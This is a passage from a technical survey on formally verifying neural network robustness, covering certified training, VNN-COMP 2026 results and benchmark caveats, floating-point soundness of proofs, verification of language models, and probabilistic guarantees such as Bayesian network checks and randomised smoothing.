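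Whether P equals NP remains open, so nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm that works for every network. Both results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the time needed for exact verification is exponential in the number of unstable units rather than of all units. A small ball may leave few units unstable, which is why the same network can be easy to check at one radius and impractical to check at a larger one.

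### Training a network to be easier to check

The number of unstable units and the looseness of the bounds depend on the weights, so training can influence them. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two ways to train for robustness. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the input the attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and reduces that bound. For a classifier, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score, then trains the network as if these were its outputs.

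An upper bound on the worst-case change can be high because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose. Training the network to lower the bound reduces both problems, so even a crude bound can be useful. Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but they are fast enough to compute at every training step. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a mix of the ordinary loss and a loss based on interval bounds, gradually increasing the perturbation radius from zero. The interval bounds became tight on these networks, and more of their predictions were provably robust than those of networks trained with more sophisticated relaxations.

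The small network shows what such an adaptation might look like. Its interval bound is loose because h1 and h2 use the same inputs with opposite effects. The simpler network 2·ReLU(x2) has the same score wherever x1 ≥ x2, and intervals give its exact range in the ball, from 0.5 to 1.5. But it lacks the original network's extra response to x2 − x1 where x1 < x2, so it will make more mistakes if the correct answer depends on that difference.

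Certified training lowers accuracy mainly because interval bounds are loosest for features that depend on one quantity cancelling another, and useful features often do. Training penalises these features even if the network is already robust, because the training loss is computed from the bound rather than the network's actual behaviour. Some of the loss of accuracy also comes from robustness itself. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images correctly. Both effects tend to grow with the training radius.

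Certified training also complicates comparisons between networks. If more predictions can be proved robust for one network than for another using interval bounds, the first network may be more robust or only easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues proved robustness for more images than had been possible with incomplete methods on the same networks, so some of the apparent fragility came from loose bounds. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen therefore recommend complete verification for such comparisons.

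## How large are the networks that can be checked, and can a proof be wrong?

A complete verifier eventually settles every question, but it may take longer than anyone can wait. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do within minutes. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, plus 245 in an extended track. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. Teams chose among rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 tools ran on one with a single graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unfinished attempt earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

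Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46.0%) |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. A year earlier, its closest rivals were NeuralSAT and PyRAT, in a field of seven tools and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. A team at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and it overtook every established verifier except the winner without a single penalty for a wrong answer.

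SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, runs a gradient attack, tries CROWN's bounds with and without adjusted slopes, and stops if it has found neither a counterexample nor a proof. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the additional techniques in the leading tools therefore serve to prove that no counterexample exists.

### What the competition's percentages leave out

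The people who proposed the benchmarks chose many instances for their difficulty, so a success rate of 93.8% does not mean that a verifier would settle the same share of questions about an ordinary network. For the benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed every image that plain CROWN could handle, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing there. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

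Other choices raise the percentage. Nearly a third of all instances come from a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters (trained numbers), and both leading tools settled all 1,080 of these instances. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 205 belong to seven image benchmarks. The overall rate therefore combines groups of problems where current tools settle almost all instances with image problems where they still often fail.

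The number of parameters says little about difficulty. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. The two vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, yet the same tool settled just 123 of their 200 instances. Several differences probably contribute:

- Some VGGNet16 instances let only one pixel change, which leaves most units stable. The transformer instances let every value in a CIFAR-10 image change by 1/255.
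- A transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and a relaxation has to bound each product.
- The selection had already removed the easy transformer images.

The number of inputs also affects whether a network can be checked. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A verifier can cut a five-dimensional region into small boxes and check each one, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, far too many for this approach.

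A high success rate may also reflect a very small radius. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its label when the camera moves, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the permitted movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, far less than any moving robot would produce.

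No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances involving three traffic-sign classifiers with one to two million parameters, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 instances, and the other nine remain unresolved.

Many competition networks are also simplified versions of real ones. The object detector has a much smaller core than the original design, and its specification covers raw outputs. For a set of database networks, the proposers replaced a tree of models with one larger network because verifiers could not handle the switch between models. The transformers use a different kind of normalisation from standard transformers. These changes are reasonable for comparing tools, but a proof about the simplified version doesn't apply to the original.

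Memory limits the size of the networks that can be checked, even when the mathematics is easy. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of interval bounds and CROWN keep the weights and the relaxation's coefficients on one graphics processor. Relating 100,000 units in one layer to 100,000 in another may take ten billion coefficients, or 40 GB at four bytes each, which is more than the 24 GB on the competition machine. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques used to train large models to spread these matrices over several processors.

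### The best certified accuracies

Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark based on six networks he had trained to be easy to verify. Its measurements are unusually complete because he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network.

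| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

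A network's true robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly throughout the ball, is at least its certified accuracy and at most its certified accuracy plus the share of images on which the verifier timed out. For the ordinary CNN-7 at 2/255, that range is 66.04% to 72.62%. For the wide version, it is 60.28% to 74.61%, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

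At 8/255, the bracket for the ordinary network runs only from 35.49% to 36.83%. Better verifiers could add little, because the network is already wrong or can be made to change its answer on more than 63% of the images. Adversarial accuracy measured with an attack gives the upper end of such a bracket, because an attack may miss counterexamples. It can be compared with certified accuracy only for the same network, norm and radius.

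The 66.04% figure is close to the upper limit of 67.49% that Zhang and Sun estimated for CIFAR-10 at this radius. If the network's predictions are robust on at least 146 of the 658 inputs that timed out, its true robust accuracy already exceeds that limit.

Across the six networks, 2,994 checks used their full 1,000 seconds without an answer, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing. Smaller networks take less time, but getting complete answers for a whole test set is still slow. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured an average of 13 hours for a set of MNIST or CIFAR-10 inputs checked one at a time, and their method of checking similar inputs together reduced this to five hours.

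Networks can be far larger if the guarantee is built into their design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so a prediction cannot change within a distance of its margin divided by √2. Computing this distance takes a single run of the network.

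On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier networks of this type. The figures in Kaulen's table are for ℓ∞ radii, so they aren't comparable with this result.

### How much depends on the random seed

Each row of Kaulen's table describes one trained network, and another training run might have given a different figure. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks with different seeds, and the share of predictions that α,β-CROWN could prove robust differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks. All ten were small four-layer residual networks, each trained until its test accuracy reached 99.4%.

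The choice of radius explains some of this variation. On average, the verifier proved 81.6% of predictions at radius 0.006 but only 22.3% at 0.008. With so steep a drop, two networks whose typical provable radii differ by 0.001 can have very different scores at 0.007. If Le and Cao had reported the largest provable radius for each network, the seeds might have looked much more alike. But anyone who relies on a pass at a fixed radius still faces the variation they describe.

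They repeated the experiment with NASA images of Mars, which the networks classify as showing frost or not. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.198 percentage points across seeds. The certified share had a standard deviation of between 4.9 and 11.8 points for radii between 0.0003 and 0.0009.

Le and Cao compare these numbers with 11 papers on certified robustness that reported no confidence intervals, including *LipNeXt*. The largest improvement in any of the papers was 9.85 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. The comparison is a good argument for training with several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and methods designed for certified robustness may vary less from run to run. Finding out would require repeating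 those experiments.

To test whether one could train ten networks and keep the most robust, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 for the Mars images. Sampling noise may explain much of the weaker result, because with 50 images per half a network's score can easily move by several points by chance, and at most radii the Mars networks differed by little more than that. Even if the ranking doesn't carry over to other images, a proof for the chosen network remains valid at the inputs where the verifier found it.

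### Language models

Language models are hard to verify because they are large and their inputs are discrete. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows why testing every possible input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words), there are Vⁿ inputs of length n, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens.

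A verifier that uses the weights can avoid this count by checking a continuous region around a text's embeddings. The usual tool is a zonotope, the set of all points c + G·b where every entry of b lies between −1 and 1. Each column of the matrix G describes how one source of uncertainty affects all the units in a layer, so a zonotope, unlike intervals, represents the dependence between units that share an input. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use zonotopes.

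*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the full GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The method checks whether the model's preferred next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

The method multiplies its error allowance by a safety factor chosen through testing, so its certificates aren't proofs in the sense used so far. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of its certificates were unsound. A factor of 2.0 removed every unsound case that the tests had found. Choosing the factor this way makes errors rarer but can't rule them out. The guarantee also covers only one next token and a small region of embeddings, so it doesn't extend to a whole answer or a rewritten question.

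*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) still describes formal tools as applicable only to small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Competition results support the claim about current tools, since the verifiers struggled with transformers about two thousand times smaller than GPT-2.

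The length of the input is a separate limit. Most verifiers for sequence models repeat their analysis for each token, so the cost grows with the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for certain state-space models, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size list of numbers forward. In the simplest case, each number h follows the rule

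h ← a·h + u,

where a is the share of the old value that remains and u comes from the new token. Suppose that a is exactly 0.9 and that perturbations can move u by up to 0.1 either way. The uncertainty r in h then follows r ← 0.9·r + 0.1. Starting from zero, it approaches 1 and never exceeds it, however long the text is. If a is uncertain too, there is still a limit as long as a stays below 1.

Xie and Alanwar extend this calculation to stacks of layers. Their certificates cover a passage repeated any number of times before the document, with each copy perturbed differently. The amount of computation depends on the length of the passage but not on the number of repetitions. Their networks are small. On one task, the best type of network classified more than 80% of unperturbed documents correctly and kept nearly all its certificates for unlimited repetition.

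Interval bounds fail for models that rotate their internal state. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step shortens the state to 85% of its length, yet the interval box grows by 20%, because a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. After enough steps the bound is useless, although the true uncertainty stays small. Using discs instead of boxes solves the problem for that example.

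### How a "proved" property can be false

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. But soundness is usually a theorem about an algorithm that uses exact real numbers, while the program people run rounds its results. The program may also contain bugs, or the network in use may differ from the one the program analysed.

Bugs can arise when a tool reads the specification it has to check. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no precise grammar and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, which Ladner and colleagues say led to subtle differences between tools. Even in a simple label specification, replacing > with ≥ changes whether a tie counts as a failure. A new version of the language, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

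Rounding is harder to remove. A computer usually stores a network's numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. The small network from the earlier sections shows how this can overturn a correct proof. Add the following term to its score z:

3·((x1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − x1).

In exact arithmetic this term is always 0, so the label is A throughout the ball of radius 0.25. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x1 + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and the term becomes −3·x1. At x0 = (0.5, 0.5), the score is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the label is B. At (0.25, 0.75), the score is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and the label is A. The label specification therefore fails when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, even though the proof contains no mistake. A verifier that calculated with 64-bit numbers would miss this failure,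 because 64-bit numbers preserve x1 almost exactly.

The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.5 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.5. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs on different machines. Le and Cao note that this happened to verifiers in the 2025 competition, where the same verification gave different results on different hardware.

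Normal training would not produce a weight of 100 million. In an ordinary network, rounding is likely to matter only when the margin is close to zero somewhere in the ball. Verifiers do encounter such cases because they look for the point with the smallest margin, which is barely above zero when the radius is just below the critical one.

According to Le and Cao, Jia and Rinard (2021) developed an efficient way to find counterexamples to false robustness claims, and a way to deliberately construct networks that exploit the rounding errors of incomplete verifiers. Le and Cao also cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025) that targets these errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. The benchmark's problems were designed to cause trouble, so the 3% is weak evidence about typical networks. But a buyer can't assume that a network from an untrusted supplier is typical.

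### Errors that the competition caught, and some that it could miss

In 2026, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong results. Agate had 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These figures combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't give a rate of false proofs. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The sentence benchmark accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties.

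Running the network is an easy way to check a counterexample, but a claimed proof is harder to check, and the scoring treats it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore get credit without proving anything. SobolBox, for example, samples the ball, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls these answers unsound, but it received credit for 204 of them, including one about a property of an image generator that no actual verifier had proved.

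On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have had a better method for these networks. But a faulty verifier that always returned "proved" could have scored just as well, because the proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. ACT's extra 77 proofs deserve little weight without independent confirmation.

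Two benchmarks address this weakness. SAT ReLU contains 100 logic puzzles written as networks, half with a solution and half without, so the right answer is known in advance. SoundnessBench contains 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient attacks.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: correct, of 100 | Penalties | SoundnessBench: correct, of 60 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
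| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The leading tools did well, and α,β-CROWN's single penalty in more than three thousand answers is reassuring. But both tests use simple ReLU networks, so they would not catch an error in, for example, the code that handles a transformer's softmax. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to determine the scores directly.

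Near the boundary of a specification, it may be unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted a small tolerance on the specification's limits, so one tool could prove the original property while another violated a slightly relaxed version, and both contradictory answers would be correct. The stricter 2026 rule requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's claim of a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools.

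Suppose a label specification fails when the margin is zero or less, and the reference program computes a margin of 0.00005 at the submitted input. The original label is still ahead, so this is not an exact violation, though another computer might compute one there. The new rule gives the tool credit without marking competing tools wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds its numbers. The rule therefore makes borderline decisions repeatable, but doesn't guarantee that they hold on every machine.

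### Making proofs more trustworthy

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. This is called outward rounding. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way, using 64-bit numbers. The recheck assumes a certain accuracy for a mathematical library, an assumption they had tested by measurement. They state that the certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a 32-bit version that might be deployed.

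A proof must allow for the network's own rounding if it is also to cover the deployed version. If the computed margin can differ from the exact one by at most η, it is enough to prove that the exact margin stays above η. For a score computed from 784 inputs between 0 and 1 with weights of size 0.05, a standard worst-case estimate for 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of about 0.002, regardless of the order of addition. An error of that size is harmless if the margin is 1. In a deep network, however, later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones, and the worst-case allowance may become so large that some true properties can't be proved.

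PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. They use graphics processors to reach larger networks, and they entered the 2026 competition on a machine that had one, so some of PyRAT's 1,586 proofs may lack that guarantee. Running only on ordinary processors would restore it, but the speed of graphics processors is a large part of what made the leading verifiers practical.

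Another approach is to have the verifier output evidence that a separate, much simpler program can check. For branch-and-bound, the evidence is a list of the splits, with the multipliers that establish the bound in each part. The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole ball and recalculates each bound with exact fractions. For the small network, the evidence would contain one split on the sign of x1 − x2 and a multiplier of β = 1 for the half where x1 is smaller. The checker could then confirm in a few lines of arithmetic that the score never falls below 0.5. A bug in the verifier's search could waste time, but it couldn't produce a false proof that the checker accepts.

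The record grows with the number of parts, so difficult proofs can take a lot of space to store and a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, ACT uses a less demanding check, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the verifier's bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but the bounds can still be wrong if every sampled value falls inside them. ACT received ten penalties despite this check.

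Even a checked proof would not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the specification allowed for it. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore ask for the smallest proven margin as well as the verdict, and test the model on the exact software and hardware that will run it.

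## What changes when the model or the perturbation is random?

So far the weights have been fixed and the check has covered every input in the ball, so the true answer has always been yes or no. Randomness can enter in three ways. Training may produce a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. The perturbation may be random, like sensor noise. Or an engineer may deliberately add noise to the input, which creates a different model that is easier to prove robust.

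When the weights or the perturbation are random, we ask how probable a failure is. If the weights are fixed, the probability of a violation somewhere in the ball is 0 or 1, so the problem reduces to the deterministic check. For random inputs, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) defines the safety level that the output reaches with at least a chosen probability. When that probability is 1, this measure equals the worst case over all possible inputs.

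Ties are a small exception. At a radius of exactly 0.5, the small network from earlier has a score of 0 along one edge of the square, so it fails the label specification. But a point drawn uniformly from the square has zero probability of landing on that edge.

### Random functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Training data narrow it to functions that fit the data. In their 2018 paper, Cardelli and colleagues turn the drop and invariance specifications into probabilities for a random function F:

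- Probabilistic safety concerns P(some x in the ball has F_i(x0) − F_i(x) > δ).
- Probabilistic invariance concerns P(some x in the ball has ‖F(x) − F(x0)‖ > δ).

The model meets the requirement if the probability is below a chosen limit, such as 1%.

Because the words "some x" are inside the probability, it covers all the points in the set jointly. In Cardelli and colleagues' example, the model is safe at each of ten points with probability 0.85, independently of the others, so the probability that it is safe at all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. Checking each point separately would therefore greatly overstate the model's safety over the set. Neighbouring outputs of a real model are correlated, which usually makes the gap smaller, but the probability that the model is safe over the whole set can't exceed the probability at its least safe point.

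For most Gaussian processes nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cardelli and colleagues derive upper bounds. For a drop, the bound is

e^(−m²/(2v)),

where v is the largest variance, anywhere in the ball, of the change in output from x0. To get m, start with the tolerance δ and subtract the largest drop in the average prediction and an allowance for random fluctuation across the ball. Suppose that δ is 0.3, the average prediction falls by at most 0.05, and the allowance is 0.1. Then m is 0.15. If the change has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, v is 0.0025 and the bound is e^−4.5, or about 1.1%. If m is zero or negative, the theorem gives no bound.

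They applied this to a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. To keep the calculation manageable, they changed only the pixels in one small patch at a time. When they raised the limit on the change to each pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound on the probability of a given drop nearly doubled for some patches and hardly changed for others. The bounds are valid for the Gaussian process but only approximately describe a network of finite width.

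### Checking sampled networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so drawing one set of weights gives an ordinary fixed network. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeatedly draw a network and run a deterministic robustness check on it. The share of networks that pass estimates the probability that a random network is robust.

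A standard formula gives the number of draws. For the estimate to be within θ of the true pass rate, except with probability γ, it is enough to have

n > ln(2/γ)/(2θ²).

Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires sampling 292 networks. By the same formula, an error of 0.01 would require about 16,400 networks, each with its own verification problem to solve. Their program recalculates the required number as it runs and can stop earlier when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. For example, about 180 networks are enough once the rate is clearly at least 0.9.

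Their experiments compared three ways of approximating the distribution over weights. They used a verifier on a network with 512 hidden units that classified images as 1s or 7s, and let only one patch of the image change. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution, gave pass rates that declined smoothly as the radius grew. Monte Carlo dropout, a faster method that randomly switches units off, gave pass rates that dropped abruptly from 1 to 0. The networks dropout produced were nearly all equally robust, and the researchers suspect that the method understates the uncertainty.

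The experiments also covered the full MNIST set, taking about two minutes per image, and a traffic-sign network with over four million weights. These tests checked each network with a gradient attack, which can miss counterexamples. The pass rates may therefore be too high by an unknown amount, which the error of 0.075 doesn't include.

### Robust models or a robust average?

Most systems that use a Bayesian neural network sample many networks, average their outputs and act on the average. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish two kinds of robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a sampled network meets the specification at every point in the ball. Decision robustness requires the averaged prediction to meet it at every point.

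The two can disagree completely. Suppose there are two equally likely models, and each loses 0.4 of its confidence at a different point of the ball:

| | At x0 | At point P | At point Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, both models fail the drop specification, so the probabilistic robustness is 0. The average falls by only 0.2, so it passes.

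Conversely, the average can fail the drop specification even when most models pass it. If, at the same point, the prediction drops by 0.25 for nine models in ten and by 0.9 for the tenth, probabilistic robustness is 90%, but the average prediction drops by 0.315, which is too much. The average is guaranteed to pass only when every model does.

Which definition to use depends on how the system makes predictions. If it averages predictions across networks, decision robustness applies. If those networks come from a saved list, their average is itself a fixed model that an ordinary verifier could in principle check. If the system uses a single sampled network, it makes more sense to check that network than to estimate how often such networks pass.

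Wicker and colleagues compute bounds on both quantities that hold with certainty rather than at a stated confidence level. They draw a box of weights around a sampled network and use interval or linear bounds to enclose the outputs for every input in the ball and every set of weights in the box. If all these outputs are safe, the box's probability counts towards the lower bound on probabilistic robustness. For decision robustness, they multiply the worst output in each box by the box's probability, add the results, and assume the worst possible output for weights outside the boxes. For example, if the boxes hold 90% of the probability and the model's confidence never falls below 0.8 in any of them, its average confidence is at least 0.72.

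They tested this on 40 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, dividing the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. They report that probabilistic robustness was above 0.98 in 74% of regions and below 0.05 in 20%, with 6% undecided. The networks were 92% accurate, and the paper concludes that roughly 18% of decisions were correct but not robust. The 18% is 92% minus 74%, which counts the undecided regions as not robust, so the true share could be nearer 12%.

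The printed settings can't produce these bounds, however. The method used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the sampled weights, a range that holds at most 98.8% of one Gaussian weight's probability. For 1,000 independent weights, a box holds at most 0.988¹⁰⁰⁰, or a few millionths, and these networks have about 5,000 weights, so five boxes can't add up to 0.98. Either the program did something different or the bounds are wrong. The same doubt applies to the paper's image results for Gaussian weights, but not to those for weights from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the distribution is a finite list. The underlying theorem is sound, but it is hard to cover a space with thousands of dimensions.

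*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) cites a 2021 framework by Berrada and colleagues that handles random inputs as well as Bayesian networks.

### Random perturbations

Now suppose the weights are fixed and the perturbation is random. We can test the model by drawing perturbations and counting failures, but this seldom finds rare failures. If one millionth of the ball causes failures, 1,000 samples drawn uniformly have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about three million samples. If 1,000 samples include no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than 0.3% of the ball causes them.

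*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes importance sampling, which draws more samples from regions where failures are possible and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The algorithm first uses a relaxation of the network to identify regions that together contain every possible failure. If those regions make up one ten-thousandth of the ball and the network fails on 1% of them, about ten of 1,000 samples drawn there will be failures. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.0001 gives the correct failure probability of one in a million. The paper describes the algorithm but doesn't test it.

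*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids sampling by reusing the linear lower bounds from worst-case verifiers such as CROWN. If the margin is at least some linear function of the input, the probability that the margin is positive is at least the probability that the linear function is positive.

The small network shows the benefit. In the ball of radius 0.25, CROWN's bound on its score, 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25, was too low to prove the drop specification with tolerance 0.6. But the bound is below the required 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 only in a small triangle at one corner, which covers 6% of the square. So the same bound proves that an evenly distributed perturbation meets the drop specification with probability at least 94%. (The true figure is 100%.)

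In Weng and colleagues' experiments, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% increased the provable radius by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. *BaB-prob* (2025) adds branch-and-bound to this kind of calculation for Gaussian noise. On toy networks, its answers matched the ground truth, while *PROVEN* failed to prove some true properties.

### Is the worst case too strict?

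Mangal and colleagues argue that a guarantee that holds with high probability is often enough. Inputs near x0 aren't equally likely, and a failure at an extremely unlikely one may be acceptable if nobody is trying to cause it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case in *PRoA*, citing an international safety guide that says some risk always remains. Engineers accept that wireless networks occasionally lose messages, as long as the rate is low enough.

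In the earlier example, a linear score has 784 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.05. If every input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the probability that the score falls by more than 1 is less than one in a hundred billion. An attacker who knows the weights can make it fall by 3.92. If the only perturbations are natural noise of this kind, requiring a worst-case proof would reject a good model. But the tiny probability is irrelevant against an attacker, who doesn't choose perturbations at random. Cardelli and colleagues prefer worst-case analysis in safety-critical uses for this reason, and their 2019 paper notes that adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

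Even without an attacker, the probability is only as accurate as the assumed noise distribution. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown, but the result then applies to the standard distribution rather than the real one. Dirt on a lens, for example, affects neighbouring pixels together and stays there for many frames, unlike noise that is independent across pixels and frames. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the model runs. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about every nine hours.

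### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against the worst case. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value in x.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how robust g must be. Let p be the probability that f returns the top class c for a noisy copy of x0, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. After a perturbation r, the probability of class c is at least

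Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ).

The perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖r‖₂, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original one. The class loses the most probability if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, c keeps more than half of the probability as long as

‖r‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so g's prediction can't change within an ℓ2 radius of about 1.16. The formula also limits the drop in the class's probability, which a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst.

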